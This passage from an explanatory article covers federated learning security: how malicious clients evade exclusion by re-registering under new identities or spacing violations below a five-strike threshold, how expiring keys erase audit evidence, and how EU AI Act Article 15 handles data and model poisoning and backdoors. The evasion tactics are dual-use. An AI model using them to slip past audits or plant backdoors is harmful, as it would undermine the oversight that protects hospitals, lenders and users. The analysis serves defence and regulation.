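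False identities weaken sanctions as well as audits. If an expelled client can return under a new name, it loses only its reputation. Lidin and colleagues make reputation more valuable by ranking clients over many rounds. In their system, the cost of eight high-end GPUs discourages anyone from running hundreds of participants at once, but it doesn't stop an expelled owner from registering the same machines again. A federation of hospitals is less vulnerable to this because its members must sign a contract under their own names.

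An attacker can also avoid exclusion by spacing out its violations. The rules that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested exclude a computer after five violations, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one of them. A computer that repeatedly committed one mild violation and then completed 100 clean steps would never reach five.

The evidence may also disappear. In Google's newer system, the decryption keys expire after a set time, 30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues. This protects users, but an auditor who learns of a harmful output two months later can no longer have a program search the uploads for its cause.

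### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, operators of some federations have a legal duty to guard against poisoning. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning). High-risk systems include many medical devices that use AI and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but would not normally include a keyboard model.

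The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, such as a language model that a federation downloads before it starts training. Most research on federated learning uses the term for manipulated updates from clients. The article doesn't mention such updates, although its general requirement of resilience could cover them. Lawyers could disagree about whether it does, because the requirement refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties" and a malicious hospital in a federation is an authorised participant.

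Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test. The provider, meaning the company or body responsible for the system, gives its evidence in the technical documentation that the Act requires elsewhere. This documentation must describe the cybersecurity measures, testing procedures and origin of the training data, and include dated and signed test reports. In a federation, the provider can't inspect the clients' data and has to rely on what they say about its origin.

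The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The dates that bind providers are in the amended text.

The Act also allows for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A federation could therefore remain legally compliant through many rounds of training after its last full assessment, even though a malicious client could plant a backdoor in any of those rounds.
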